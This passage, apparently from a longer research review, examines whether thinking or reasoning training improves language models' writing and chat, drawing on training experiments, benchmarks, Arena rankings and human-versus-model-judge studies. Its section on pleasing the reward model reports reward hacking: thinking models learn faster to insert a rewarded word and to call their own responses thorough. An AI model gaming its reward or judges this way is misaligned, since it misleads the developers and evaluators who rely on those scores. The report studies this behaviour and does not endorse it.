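Reflection and revision, which Liu and colleagues credit for the improvement, account for roughly 2 to 4 of the 12.0 points. Imitating reflection and revision beat imitating a larger reasoning model by about 2 points, both before and after reinforcement learning, and rewarding good reflections added another 1.6. The rest of the improvement came from training on good writing by any of these methods, with reinforcement learning alone adding 6.6 points. This favours the explanation that developers had not rewarded writing enough.

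Liu and colleagues had expected reflection to help with faults such as factual errors and missed instructions, because a judge can identify those more objectively than bad style. But on WritingBench, about 30% of the useful revisions fixed such faults, while the other 70% improved more general qualities such as clarity, coherence and depth.

All these scores come from model judges. Three human experts reviewed the judges' verdicts on 100 responses and agreed with about 90% of them, but agreeing with a verdict that comes with reasons is easier than reaching the same verdict independently. The check also used responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B rather than the newly trained model, so it doesn't show that people would prefer the new model's writing.

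### The same training with and without thinking

In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) separated the two explanations more directly. They trained small models on about 7,500 real chat requests, using a reward model to score the responses. Each model wrote a plan before responding, and the reward depended only on the response. They also trained a twin of each model on the same requests, with the same reward model and algorithm, that responded without writing a plan first.

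Some pairs of models began reinforcement learning directly from a base model. Others first learned to imitate responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash. These responses included a written plan for the thinking model but not for the non-thinking model. The table gives scores out of 100 on a creative writing test, in which GPT-4.1 judges 96 story chapters. The last column gives the effect of thinking on the average of three chat benchmarks.

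| Starting model and training | Before | Trained, no thinking | Trained, thinking | Effect of thinking on writing | Effect of thinking on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning only | 30.2 | 47.5 | 49.0 | +1.5 | +5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning only | 39.1 | 50.7 | 54.0 | +3.3 | +5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both stages | 30.2 | 84.2 | 80.9 | −3.3 | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, both stages | 39.1 | 60.9 | 65.7 | +4.8 | +3.7 |
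| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both stages | 55.0 | 83.6 | 84.3 | +0.7 | +8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both stages | 49.8 | 72.6 | 75.6 | +3.0 | +7.4 |

Training without thinking raised the creative writing scores by 12 to 54 points, while thinking changed them by −3.3 to +4.8 points. Much of the gain in the lower four rows came from imitating Gemini, but the first two rows involve no imitation and show the same pattern. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the comparisons with two other training algorithms. Across all 18 pairs, thinking helped creative writing in 15, by an average of 2.8 points.

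Both explanations are therefore partly right. Writing improved a great deal once the researchers trained the models on open-ended requests, and most of that improvement didn't require thinking. Thinking improved stories a little further and chat somewhat more, where requests such as planning a trip or outlining an essay involve more constraints to track.

Even this modest benefit depended on training. When Bhaskar and colleagues only asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct to plan first, its creative writing score fell from 59.4 to 54.8 and its AlpacaEval score from 42.0 to 21.8. In mathematics, the same kind of instruction helps ordinary chat models a great deal. The trained models also needed far less thinking for writing than a contest problem requires. One scored 80.9 on creative writing with about 260 tokens of thinking and 82.7 with more than 512. Cutting its thinking off before 128 tokens lowered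 the score to 73.3, well below the 84.2 of a counterpart that did no thinking. Comparisons that cut a model's thinking short can therefore overstate the value of thinking for writing too.

#### Reasoners trained mainly on mathematics

Models that learned to reason mainly from mathematics did worse on open-ended requests. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 60.0 on creative writing, while the base Llama that Bhaskar and colleagues trained to think about chat scored 80.9. Their averages across the chat and writing tests were 19.9 and 46.8, respectively.

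The contrast is less clear among models built on Qwen. OpenThinker2-7B, the best of the mathematics reasoners they tested, scored 68.4 on creative writing, compared with 65.7 for the base Qwen model trained to think about chat. SimpleRL-Zoo, which applies reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base Qwen2.5-7B, scored 53.2, almost the same as the 54.0 for reinforcement learning on chat applied to the same model. However, SimpleRL-Zoo did much worse on two of the three chat benchmarks. As in the experiments by Yin and colleagues, part of what a base model gains from training on mathematics is probably the ability to respond properly to any request.

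#### Pleasing the reward model

A thinking model may also be better at exploiting the reward. Bhaskar and colleagues added a bonus for any response that contained the word "absolutely". After 70 updates, the thinking model used the word in 96% of its responses and the model without thinking in 19%, though both reached about 95% by update 100. In the ordinary training runs, the share of responses that described themselves as thorough or comprehensive rose by 22 percentage points with thinking and 11 without.

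Some of the benefit of thinking could therefore be skill at getting high scores from the reward model, and perhaps from the model judges in the benchmarks too. In a blind human ranking, the thinking version of Llama beat the non-thinking version on 31 of 50 chat requests (62%). That supports a real improvement in chat, but the margin could still be chance, and the requests weren't specifically for creative writing.

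### When developers reward writing too

Once a developer rewards writing during training, writing is no longer an untreated comparison domain. Another experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues shows how much this changes the estimate. They started from one thinking version of Llama 3.1 8B and trained copies of it for 120 updates each on mathematics graded against an answer key, on chat scored by a reward model, or on an equal mix of the two.

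| Reinforcement learning on | Change on MATH-500 | Change on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +5.9 | −1.2 | 7.1 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | +5.2 | +9.3 | −4.1 |
| Chat | +0.6 | +22.6 | −22.0 |

The first two copies gained almost the same amount in mathematics, but the second copy's estimate is 11.2 points lower and has the opposite sign. Someone who saw only the second copy's scores might conclude that reasoning training helps uncheckable tasks more than mathematics. Similarly, in the training by Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gained 12.0 points on WritingBench while its AIME 2025 score fell from 67.3 to 64.8, for an estimate of −14.5.

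Developers have several ways to reward open-ended writing, and some don't need a judge. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a good reference response to each request. A language model picks out the reference's key points and the words that express them, and writes small programs that check features such as length and formatting. During training, the reward depends on how many of the key words a response contains in the right order and on whether it passes these checks. Training with this reward raised the AlpacaEval score of the base model Qwen2.5-3B from 0.8 to 23.7, compared with 22.4 when training with a reward model and 21.1 with a model judge that used a rubric.

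The study also includes a placebo, random rewards on the same requests, which Yin and colleagues' experiment lacked. Random rewards raised AlpacaEval only from 0.8 to 3.7, so most of the gain came from the information in the reward. On MATH, random rewards added 5.7 points and the keyword reward added 6.6. Accurate rewards on chat requests therefore mattered a lot for this small model's chat performance but hardly at all for its mathematics. With the 7-billion-parameter version, neither reward changed the MATH score by much more than a point.

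*Native Reasoning Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that needs only questions paired with good answers. The model writes a chain of thought, and the method measures the probability the model then assigns to each word of the good answer. Chains of thought that make the answer more probable receive more reward, and one version gives extra weight to words the model found hard to predict. A developer could apply this to letters or essays as easily as to mathematics.

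These methods make it harder to separate verifiable from unverifiable domains, because a program can score a letter by its keywords even if it can't assess the letter's quality. They also prevent later model pairs from repeating the o1 comparison. DeepSeek rewarded general requests in the last stage of R1's training, and OpenAI reports improving GPT-5's writing. If such a model improves equally in mathematics and writing, that would not show that answer keys are unimportant, because its developer may have trained both effectively. If writing still lags, it may have received less training or a worse reward.

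Even the o1 comparison may have lacked an untreated domain, because OpenAI did not list the tasks it rewarded and GPT-4o had probably already received preference training that covered writing.

### Readers' votes on creative writing

Human votes avoid the problem of model judges, and by 2026 people had cast many votes on thinking and non-thinking versions of the same model. Arena (2026), formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks 425 models by visitors' votes on creative writing. The table gives their positions on 22 November 2026, with 1 the best.

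| Model | Rank with thinking | Rank without |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 | 157 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 113 | 140 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 132 | 117 |
| Grok 4.1 | 85 | 80 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 206 | 185 |

Thinking helps in half of these cases and hurts in the other half. The developer seems to matter, since in the full list thinking versions rank higher for six of seven Claude models but only one of four DeepSeek models. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, which may be small. Arena rates Claude Opus 4.7 at 1,489 with high effort and 1,482 in the entry without an effort label, presumably the one without extended thinking. A seven-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 51%.

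Thinking may help more on difficult requests. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, based on votes up to December 2025, the typical thinking model rated 15 points higher with expert users than with general ones, while the typical non-thinking model rated 9 points lower. But Claude Opus 4.5's advantage with experts was larger when thinking was off (85 points) than when it was on (52), and these figures aren't specific to writing.

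Arena also ranks the original pair in creative writing, with o1-preview at 169th and the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o at 203rd and 216th. OpenAI's trainers had leaned toward GPT-4o for personal writing, so whether o1-preview writes better than GPT-4o depends on the kind of writing or on who is judging. The full o1 ranks 152nd, well behind a March 2025 version of GPT-4o at 92nd and GPT-4.5 at 71st. OpenAI apparently found ways to improve a chat model's writing by more than o1 did, although the later GPT-4o may have been trained on reasoning models' outputs.

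*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is a blind study in which seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories written from the same premises. The table gives the share of votes for the reasoning model.

| Pair | Overall preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 over V3 | 42.9% | 27.4–57.5% |
| GPT-5 at automatic effort over GPT-4o | 60.0% | 43.4–77.5% |
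| GPT-5 at high effort over GPT-4o | 62.9% | 45.7–80.8% |

All the intervals include 50%, and the study could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more. R1 and V3 are the better pair to compare because they share a base model, though V3 had learned from R1's outputs. Readers found R1's stories more emotionally provoking (61.4%) but leaned towards finding V3's more engaging. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many ways, any of which could explain its lead. For example, its sentences were 6.5 words shorter on average, and readers tended to prefer stories with shorter sentences.

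### Readers and model judges disagree

The researchers also had language models score the same stories, using a method that had matched human ratings fairly well on an earlier collection (a correlation of 0.64). The model judge preferred the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%), while people gave it 55.2% of their votes. The judge chose R1 over V3 in 19 of 20 pairs, even though readers leaned towards V3. Its preference for R1 was consistent but small, averaging 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

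A judge like this would make the advantage of mathematics over writing look too small. This bias makes Liu and colleagues' results more striking, because they found almost no benefit from thinking even with model judges. It is more of a problem for Bhaskar and colleagues, who found an average benefit of 2.8 points, which is small enough that the bias could explain it.

Other studies suggest that the disagreement is not specific to reasoning models. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared people's and models' ratings of stories by human writers. Agreement was weak even where it was statistically significant, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked literature reviews written by people above those written by AI, but a model judge gave the human reviews an Elo rating of 310 and GPT-5.2's reviews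 a rating of 2,490.

Human preference is also a complicated standard because readers often disagree. In the short-story study, two readers agreed on their overall preference only 52% of the time, barely more than chance. Individual readers chose the reasoning model in 37% to 80% of pairs, and most were consistent about which qualities they valued. A win rate near 50% can therefore hide a real change in style that some readers like and others dislike. This could also have happened with o1-preview's personal writing.

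Experts and lay readers can disagree about what counts as an improvement. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared imitations of 50 acclaimed authors by trained writers and language models. When the models worked from examples in the prompt, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned models on the authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version in 62%. This large improvement, in a domain without an answer key, came from training on good prose rather than from a verifiable reward. Lay readers preferred the AI versions both before and after fine-tuning, so a study that asked only them could have missed the improvement.
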